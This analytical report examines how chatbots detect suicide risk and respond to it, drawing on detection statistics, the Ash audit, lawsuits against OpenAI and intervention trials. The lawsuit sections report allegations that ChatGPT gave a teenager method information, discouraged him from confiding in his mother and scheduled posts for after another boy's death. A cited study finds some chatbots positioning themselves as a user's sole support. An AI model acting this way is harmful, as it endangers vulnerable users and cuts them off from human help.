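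The user sees the message in step 3 before anyone has reviewed the conversation, so a false flag can affect the user even if reviewers later dismiss it. The friend or relative is better protected from false flags because reviewers screen them before an alert is sent. In the earlier example, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flagged 1,200 users in a million correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, they would send 1,080 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Review would therefore raise the share of alerts that are correct from 55% to 92%, but lower the share of true cases that lead to an alert from 80% to 72%.

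The real improvement may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that reviewers and the detector make unrelated mistakes. Both work from the same words, so realistic first-person fiction could mislead both.

Episodes of heightened suicidal ideation often last only one to three hours. An hour is quick for a human review, but part of the episode may have passed before the contact hears anything.

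### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI reported in an October 2025 post that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations.

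To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and looked for such conversations in real use. The company calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It does not report how many of the conversations human reviewers read or how often its detection system was wrong.

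The same post puts the share of messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent at 0.05%, or one in 2,000. This figure uses a broader definition than the 0.15% for users. It includes implicit signs and covers ideation as well as planning, so a message that hints at wanting to disappear might count even if its sender isn't among the 0.15%. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

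The share of ChatGPT messages related to suicide is close to the share in the phone research, where 0.06% of the younger children's entries were suicide-related. However, the phone research also counted jokes and worries about friends, and people send ChatGPT many messages about work and homework, which lowers its share.

OpenAI says in a footnote that its detection trades some precision for recall: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

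This trade-off affects the estimate as well as the individual flags. If *f* is the share of users a detector flags, the true share *p* is

*p* = (*f* − (1 − *Sp*)) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

where *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The table shows what the true share would be if 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged, and the detector had a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True share of users |
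|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity reduces the estimate by two-thirds. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but the post doesn't mention a correction. The figure is good evidence that these conversations are very numerous but a small share of all use. It is too uncertain to show, for example, whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

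OpenAI also estimated that its updates had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Without a starting rate, readers can't tell how common these replies still are. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI's posts on the subject from February and May 2026 contain no newer estimate of how many users show these signs.

### What clinicians found in conversations with Ash

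Readers have to take OpenAI's estimate largely on trust. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more open account of Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The researchers audited 20,000 real conversations and had clinicians read some of them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the other two are at universities.

Ash has two layers of protection. The first is the conversational model, which Slingshot AI trained partly on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed. It can offer crisis resources, such as the US 988 lifeline, in its replies.

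The second layer is a separate classifier that monitors the user's messages and has no access to the conversational model's replies. A fast model first converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and flags anything that might be relevant. A slower language model then filters out false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person, and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Because the classifier works independently, the banner can appear while Ash continues an ordinary conversation, for example about an attempt many years ago.

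For the audit, the researchers added a third detector, a language model acting as a judge, and ran it four times on every conversation. Two psychologists read the conversations that the judge flagged but the live classifier had missed, and a third psychologist settled their disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
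| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal ideation or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The researchers made the rule stricter in December because the September rule had produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep up with. Other companies that rely on human review would face the same constraint, since their reviewers' time limits the recall their systems can have.

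The live classifier missed 80 conversations that the psychologists confirmed as true cases. It caught 456 others, which nobody checked, so it found at most 85% of the true cases among the judge's flags. Ash had offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of the 80 it missed, which is good evidence for having two layers. In one conversation, the classifier missed a private shorthand that the user had explained earlier, but the conversational model recognised it and gave crisis resources.

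All three failures involved non-suicidal self-injury. One depended on the meaning of an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. The third user had received crisis resources the week before, and after the conversation left feedback that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The audit counts this conversation as a failure because Ash did not offer a helpline, though a far less helpful conversation that included the number would have passed.

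Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. This understates the failure rate, because the psychologists found no ideation or self-injury in 264 of the 800. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate is 3.75%. If every conversation the classifier caught was a true case and received a banner, the rate among all true cases is 3 in 536, or about 0.6%.

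### Six true cases in a random sample

These figures still depend on the judge, because a conversation that the judge and the classifier both missed would never have reached a clinician. The researchers therefore had clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what any detector had found.

The clinicians found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six of the 600 conversations. At the stricter setting, the judge had flagged 11, including all six. Its results were:

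- Sensitivity: 6 of 6, or 100%
- Specificity: 589 of 594, or 99.2%
- Positive predictive value: 6 of 11, or 54.5%

The judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations, but nearly half of its flags were false. The researchers consider this acceptable because a clinician then reads each flagged conversation.

The 100% sensitivity is based on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The lower limit is 54% because a judge with that true sensitivity, which would miss nearly half of all cases, would still catch all six about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025). The positive predictive value is also imprecise, with an interval from about 23% to 83%.

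Ash offered crisis resources in all six conversations. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that it fails to offer them when needed in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only about 1% of conversations called for crisis resources, so a chatbot that never offered them would fail in only about 1% of conversations. For someone who is suicidal, the relevant figure is Ash's failure rate among the true cases. Zero failures in six is compatible with a rate as high as 39%, because at that rate the chance of six successes would still be about 5% (0.61⁶). Ash also succeeded in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, which is stronger evidence that the real rate is much lower.

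The predictive value also depends on who uses Ash. People come to it for mental health support, and about one conversation in 100 contained ideation or self-injury. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on a general chatbot where 0.15% of conversations were true cases, only about 15% of its flags would be correct. That figure could range from 7% to 33% because of uncertainty in the judge's specificity alone.

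All these results are based on what people wrote. The clinicians never met the users, and nobody tracked who later attempted suicide. The audit also combines suicidal ideation and non-suicidal self-injury under one label, and it covers only people who agreed to share their conversations for research. Users who want to hide what they are going through may be less likely to agree.

### Raine v. OpenAI

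Court cases start with a death and work back to what the person wrote. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes in unusual detail what OpenAI's detection system registered before his death. The account is the family's, and the figures below are allegations.

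According to the family, OpenAI's moderation technology analysed every message and image that Adam sent and estimated the probability that each belonged to categories such as self-harm. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16.

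The family alleges that none of this stopped any conversation, although OpenAI could end conversations, direct users to help and send messages for human review. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

If the figures are right, the number of responses would have depended heavily on the choice of trigger. A rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have been triggered 23 times, and one set at 50% would have been triggered 181 times. A rule based on the weekly number of flags could have detected the rise over four months, which is the kind of within-person change researchers look for before a crisis.

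The increase in flagged messages may partly reflect heavier use, though. The family alleges that Adam and ChatGPT also exchanged far more messages over time, eventually more than 650 a day, so the share that was flagged may not have grown. That would matter to a researcher testing whether someone's language had changed, but it matters much less to a company deciding whether a person should read the conversation, because 20 flagged messages in a week from a 16-year-old are a good reason to look, however many other messages there were.

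On the day he died, Adam sent a photograph connected with his plans. The family alleges that the moderation system gave it a self-harm score of 0%, even though ChatGPT's written reply acknowledged what he was asking. A classifier that scores each item separately can miss an image whose meaning depends on earlier messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed textbook warning signs". This implies that the company did not analyse Adam's chats in this way.

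OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's lawyers argued in their reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also argued that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and felt ignored. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

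Both accounts suggest that ChatGPT mostly detected that the user might be in danger. OpenAI's defence is that it referred the user to crisis resources more than 100 times. The dispute is largely about what ChatGPT did next. The family describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting getting help and then carrying on with the conversation. They also quote an August 2025 OpenAI post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

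Only the full transcripts could show how the flags relate to the referrals, such as whether the highest-scoring messages drew a referral. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal in November 2025. It says the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what should become public.

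Raine v. OpenAI is now part of a larger proceeding. The court's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT lawsuits in a petition for coordination. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal, reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by the beginning of December. It also reports that a central legal question is still in dispute, namely whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

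### A later case, and what cases can show

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a lawsuit on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's summary of the allegations, Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and asked whether he should kill himself. In April he asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it complied. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services when he disclosed his thoughts.

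No one would have needed a subtle language marker to recognise the risk in those messages, or in many of the messages in the Raine complaint. If the families' accounts are accurate, better measurement of pronouns or emotional tone would have added very little in either case, and what happened after the disclosure mattered far more.

ChatGPT has changed since both deaths. OpenAI announced Trusted Contact and the safety summaries in May 2026, a few weeks after Mathias died. Trusted Contact is only for adults, so he could not have used it.

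A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, for instance that a system can detect hundreds of warning signs without anyone reading the conversation. It can also help show whether the failure was in the detector, the threshold or the response. Such cases are valuable because a random sample of a few hundred conversations would almost certainly include no deaths. But a case cannot establish that a different response would have saved the person's life.

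Cases also cannot show how often people who give the same signals come to no harm, because lawyers and journalists select cases by their outcome. As a rough calculation, if ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at the general population rate of 0.01% a year, about 1,700 of them die in an average week, whether or not the chatbot plays any part. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.35 million users show explicit signs of planning or intent in the same week. Even if everyone who died were among them, about one in 800 of these users would die that week. Some of the others would attempt suicide, and many more would need help.

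The same calculation shows why the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm chatbots do. With that many users, many deaths would follow chatbot use by coincidence, and many deaths that a chatbot did contribute to may never lead to a lawsuit.

A rise in flags like the one in the Raine complaint, from two or three a week to more than 20, could indicate far greater risk than a single explicit message. OpenAI could count how many users show that pattern. Finding out what happened to them would be harder, since the company usually can't tell whether someone who stops writing has died, recovered or switched to another chatbot.

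## What happens after a flag: trials and field experience

After a system flags a message, the company's response can range from having the chatbot ask a question to calling the police. Randomised trials have tested only the mildest responses. Most of the evidence on more intrusive responses has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether people would have done just as well without the intervention.

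### Asking about suicidal thoughts

Research gives little support to the common fear that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. *What's the harm in asking?* (Polihronis and colleagues) combined eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-injury with people who were not. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, though the reviewers want more high-quality trials before ruling out harm.

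Asking people about suicide may even help them a little. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found that suicidal ideation fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, after people took part in studies with suicide-related content, though some of that fall might have happened anyway. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes stronger evidence from a randomised trial in schools. Pupils who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than pupils who did not, and high-risk pupils who answered them were less distressed than high-risk pupils who did not.

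Repeated questions can make some people feel worse even when the group's average does not worsen. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions to 82 people with current suicidal ideation four times a day for three weeks. Their recorded mood did not worsen on average, but 22% said afterwards that the questions had lowered their mood, and 18% that the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed 83 young outpatients in China who answered questions three times a day. Their suicidal thoughts decreased overall, but the change varied from person to person.

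These studies used questionnaires and interviews, not chatbots. They still give good reason for a chatbot to ask one direct question after an ambiguous remark, the step chatbots most often missed in the VERA-MH test, but much less reason to ask again in every reply.

### The Koko trial

The most informative trial of what to do after a flag took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where users anonymously help one another with stressful situations. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short automated exercise could persuade people in crisis to use the services the app recommended (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*).

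Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to a treatment or control group at sign-up. A classifier then checked every post for signs of serious, imminent physical harm, whether self-inflicted or from abuse, and three human moderators reviewed any post it could not classify with confidence. The 1,580 users flagged this way all saw a list of crisis services. Users in the control group then carried on as normal. Koko's bot asked users in the treatment group how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% answered "very likely".

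The others in the treatment group could choose from a menu of reasons for not using the services. These were the most common:

- just wanting to chat (53%)
- not wanting anyone to call the police (43%)
- finding their thoughts too intense (31%)
- not trusting professionals (20%)
- having no phone (14%)

Each choice brought up a short reply. For example, users who feared a police visit read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

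Several hours later, the bot asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. That is a relative increase of 23% (confidence interval 3% to 46%), or one extra person using a service for every 11 in the treatment group.

However, only 41% of flagged users answered the follow-up question. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. The answers may also be unreliable. Of the users who told the bot it had misclassified them, 41% later said they had tried a crisis service, as did 48% of those who had posted about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had denied a real crisis. Some may instead have counted just opening a link as trying a service.

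The trial also can't show which part of the exercise worked. Nobody asked the control group how likely they were to use the services, and that question alone might have prompted some people to act. The trial measured whether people reported using a service, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt better or was safer. One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

Koko's figures also show how the base rate affects precision. In a test on more than 10,000 labelled posts, the classifier had a sensitivity of 64%, a specificity of 98% and a precision of 90%, which imply that about one in five test posts was a true case. In the trial, the system flagged only 5.4% of the users who posted. If the same sensitivity and specificity applied to users, about 65% of the flags would be right. When the bot asked, 65.5% of flagged users agreed that they were in crisis. The match may be partly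 luck, since moderators reviewed the doubtful posts and some users may have hidden a crisis, but it suggests that the 90% estimate was too high for the trial.

### A similar exercise on a helpline's website

A Dutch trial in 2022 measured behaviour directly and found no such benefit. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues recruited people who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to contact the national helpline, 113. All had taken a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's website. Each participant chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. One group then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other read general advice.

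On the last screen, participants could press "exit" or "helpline". Among those who reached it, 33.1% of the group with tailored messages chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. More people dropped out of the tailored group. Counting everyone randomised, 20% of the tailored group and 24% of the others chose the helpline.

The tailored messages raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but did not change what they did immediately afterwards. This is a reason to be cautious about the Koko result, which relied entirely on self-reports. The two trials do not directly contradict each other, though. Both Dutch groups had to name their reason for holding back, whereas Koko's control group did not, so naming the reason may help even if the tailored message adds little.

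In the Dutch trial, about a third of each group chose the helpline, while fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. The trial's volunteers may have been unusually willing to seek help, but they also had to choose between two buttons on the last screen. A chatbot company could easily test whether a choice like that works better than a banner.

### Whether chatbot referrals lead to help

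There is much less evidence on referrals from today's chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the helpline Crisis Text Line, reports that no research has examined whether young people use the services chatbots recommend. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, calls for studies of what happens to people after a chatbot responds.

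The closest evidence comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which surveyed 53 US adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly referred them to one. One person found the repeated referrals frustrating and went to sleep without calling. But 60% took some other helpful step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional help and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

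These results come from people who had chosen to use AI, and most of them were satisfied with it. Only four described turning to it with active suicidal thoughts, and more than half had never tried a helpline. The survey therefore can't show that referrals fail for people in suicidal danger. But it suggests that a company that counts only helpline calls would miss much of the help people seek. A chatbot could suggest contacting a particular friend or the person's own therapist, as well as giving a helpline number.

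People who call crisis lines often feel better afterwards. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all nine reported less suicidal distress after the calls. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) cites a study of a US crisis chat service in which nearly half of suicidal users were less suicidal by the end of the chat. Some of this improvement would have happened without the call or chat, since intense suicidal thoughts often pass within hours. The same article cites a study of follow-up calls from crisis counsellors, in which 80% of the callers interviewed believed the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

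### When the user says no

Most people in both trials were reluctant to contact a crisis service, so users are likely to refuse when a chatbot recommends one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then asked to talk about medieval history.

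Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, almost always in its first reply, but they differed in how long they continued after the help was refused. Out of ten refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help after an average of 0.01, meaning it nearly always stopped at the first, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it after an average of 9.94. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

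Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but hardly ever asked about safety once the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 91% of its replies during the conversation about medieval history. No trial shows which approach helps most, and the research on repeated questioning covers a few questions a day, far fewer than one per message.

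Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user, the approach used in Koko's exercise. The test was limited because the scripted user never softened or explained a refusal. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

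### Alerting a friend or relative

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult choose someone whom OpenAI may alert after a human review. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports mixed views of it. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup simple when she tried it, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts had told her and her colleagues in focus groups that they wanted to be able to name a trusted person in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

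Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many people who are suicidal believe they are a burden, which makes it harder for them to name a contact. Lockman added that a settings menu can't help someone work out whom to choose, as a clinician can. She still considered the feature another chance to connect people with human support.

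NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when a user seems to be in distress. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said it would be better to offer it to everyone before any emergency.

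OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no numbers. It has not reported how often contacts received alerts, whether they got in touch, or how users felt about it. Without this information, nobody can say whether the feature protects people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the need for such a feature with the case of a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

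### Samaritans Radar

An earlier attempt to involve friends failed because it didn't involve the person at risk. In October 2014, Samaritans, a UK charity that runs a helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. The app emailed its users whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted phrases that it associated with distress. The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this, and the app didn't tell them when it sent an alert.

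Many Twitter users objected, including people with mental health problems. They feared the app would make them less willing to write openly, and that a stalker or bully could sign up to learn when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently in 2015.

More accurate detection would not have answered these objections, and an app that found distress more reliably would have been more useful to a bully. Trusted Contact avoids the problem by letting users choose who receives the alert, but it doesn't cover users who choose nobody.

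### Alerting clinicians

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of a chatbot that alerts clinicians. The study recruited 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety through websites for research volunteers. In July 2026, they began a month of using Sona, a chatbot that supports general well-being. The clinical team received an alert if a user reported any thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead on a questionnaire, or if a language model found signs of danger in a finished conversation.

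Over the month, 172 users triggered 284 alerts, 234 from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. A clinician first tried to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average. Reaching users was the weakest step in the process. The same detector had caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal ideation in a separate benchmark, but the team reached only 73 of the 172 users (42%).

Text messages accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, so some people who ignore a call will answer a text. More than half of the users whom clinicians never reached kept talking to Sona, so the chatbot could still encourage them to reply. Clinicians worked around the clock only on weekdays, which left a staffing gap at weekends, when eight of the 50 conversation alerts came.

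The clinicians completed 71 assessments with 53 of the users they reached. In 30 assessments, the person reported no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt. In 40, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but was not thinking of suicide at the time. Only one person was having suicidal thoughts during the assessment.

Glasner and colleagues also interviewed seven users who had set off alerts. Several appreciated hearing from a person, including some who felt they hadn't needed it. Many were surprised, even though the app had warned them that someone might call, and one was uneasy about giving emergency contact details to an unexpected caller. Seven people who agreed to a paid interview can't represent those who ignored the calls. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented harm.

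### Alerts from social media and schools

In 2017, Facebook introduced AI to look for posts about suicide. The system analysed the wording of a post and of friends' comments, and trained staff decided whether to show support options or, in urgent cases, contact the local emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many lives were saved, what the visits were like or how many people in danger the system missed.

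In US schools, software such as Gaggle scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm, violence and other problems. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Educators also told the Associated Press that such software had saved lives. A tool that finds a few pupils in serious danger may justify many unnecessary checks if a counsellor talks privately with each pupil, but far fewer if the police do the checking.

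### Police visits and hospital admission

Only one person in the Sona study was having suicidal thoughts when assessed. That person had also set off an alert a month earlier, but clinicians couldn't make contact then. This time the person answered text messages and described concrete plans, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact, so they asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, which the service arranged with the police. During the visit, the person denied any intent, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. A single case can't show whether the visit averted an attempt.

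A police visit can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns that these visits are especially risky for minority groups who face more police violence. In the Koko trial, fear of the police was the second most common reason for not using a crisis service. OpenAI therefore explains on a help page that crisis line staff rarely involve the emergency services and try to work with the caller first. If people believed that a chatbot might send the police, some would stop mentioning suicide to it and would then not receive any of the other responses either.

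A visit can lead to involuntary admission, which is meant to keep people safe but may not always do so. Economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied this in 2025 using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there admit people more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a person sees. Among people whom some doctors would admit and others would not, admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following three months. The result comes from one county and doesn't cover people whom every doctor would admit. But uncertain chatbot flags would tend to produce these borderline cases.

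### Comparing the costs

The more intrusive the response to a flag, the more harm a false alarm does. The harm from a missed case depends on which other responses are still available.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question | Brief awkwardness, or lower mood in some people if repeated often | An ambiguous sign stays unclear, so stronger responses may never follow |
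| A helpline number | Irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off | The person may not learn of a service, though many would not have used it |
| An alert to a chosen contact | Embarrassment, worry and possibly lost trust | Someone who has told nobody remains alone |
| A call from a clinician | Surprise and wasted staff time | Nobody assesses how serious the danger is |
| A police visit | Fear, possible violence or detention, and less willingness to seek help | Possibly a death, if the danger is immediate |

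The Sona assessments show why one threshold won't work for all of these responses. For a helpline number, a true case is anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, since they might find it useful. Of the 71 assessments, 41 (58%) met that definition. At that rate, showing the number after every alert would be worthwhile even if the benefit to a person who needed it were only as large as the harm to a person who didn't.

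For a police visit, a true case is someone in immediate danger. Only one of the 71 assessments (1.4%) met even the looser standard of current suicidal thoughts. If the same alerts had sent police directly, there would have been 70 unneeded visits for each needed one. For the visits to do more good than harm overall, a needed visit would have to do more than 70 times as much good as an unneeded visit did harm. With so few cases, the true share could be as high as 7.6%, but that would still mean about 12 unneeded visits for each needed one. These figures cover only people who answered the clinicians, and those who didn't may have been in more or less danger.

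A clinician's call changes this calculation because it adds information. Police sent before the call would have had a 1.4% chance of finding someone with current suicidal thoughts. After the call, the clinician knew that this person had such thoughts and a plan. A company can therefore set a low threshold for asking a user a question and require much stronger evidence, such as the user's answer, before it involves anyone else.

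## Consent, privacy and law: when a chatbot should act

People who agree on the evidence about language markers can still disagree about what a chatbot should do with them. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot most days about her job and her life. Over two weeks, she uses "I" words and absolutist words increasingly often, but she never mentions suicide or self-harm.

Suppose 1% of users like her have suicidal thoughts they haven't mentioned. The likelihood ratios worked out earlier were about 1.5 for "I" words and 1.9 for absolutist words. If the two markers are treated as independent, the probability that she has such thoughts rises from 1% to about 3%. That estimate is generous, because the ratios come from comparisons between people, not from changes within one person. Her language may have changed only because she stopped asking about spreadsheets and started writing about a break-up.

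### The duty to act

The case for acting starts from what the company knows. A passer-by who has no idea that someone is in danger does nothing wrong by walking on, but a company whose software analyses every message can't plead ignorance. OpenAI argued this way when it announced alerts to parents of teenagers. It admitted that some would be false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

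Ateev Mehrotra, a professor at Brown University, said in Fortune (2025) that doctors can hold a patient against their will, which "we as a society have decided is OK", while chatbots mostly give out a helpline number and leave the rest to the person. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained in risk assessment who can connect them with care.

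This view favours an unintrusive response to the invented user, such as showing a helpline number, because about 3,000 of every 100,000 users like her would have suicidal thoughts. Alerting a relative is much harder to defend, because about 97,000 of the 100,000 alerts would concern people without such thoughts.

The comparison with doctors also has limits. A doctor who detains a patient has examined them first. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when and how to act, and that AI systems have neither.

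A duty to involve trained humans would also require a large staff. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, OpenAI would need about 5,600 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages it has to read. If a company acted on every warning sign at this scale, most of its actions would be automated.

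### Privacy and the willingness to confide

The objection to covert inference is that it takes away users' choice about what to reveal. A company that estimates a user's suicide risk from her use of pronouns has obtained information she didn't choose to share, even if the estimate is correct and nobody acts on it.

After OpenAI described its monitoring in August 2025, heise online objected in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that the company was apparently always reading along. Saltz and Leibowicz write that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law. Users therefore disclose intimate details without knowing how long a company will keep them or whether it will train models on them.

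Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 people, most of whom had experienced depression. Respondents saw possible benefits in analysing social media posts for signs of depression, but a majority considered it intrusive and would not consent to it for their own posts. They also said they posted less when their mood was low, so a system based on their posts would have the least information when it mattered most. The survey concerned social media and targeted advertising for mental health care, so opinions about chatbots may differ.

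A more practical worry is that people will stop confiding. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the path from distress to treatment as a series of filters: a person must recognise the problem, disclose it, get a referral and reach care. Fear of involuntary hospital admission stops many people at disclosure. In *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary admission. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

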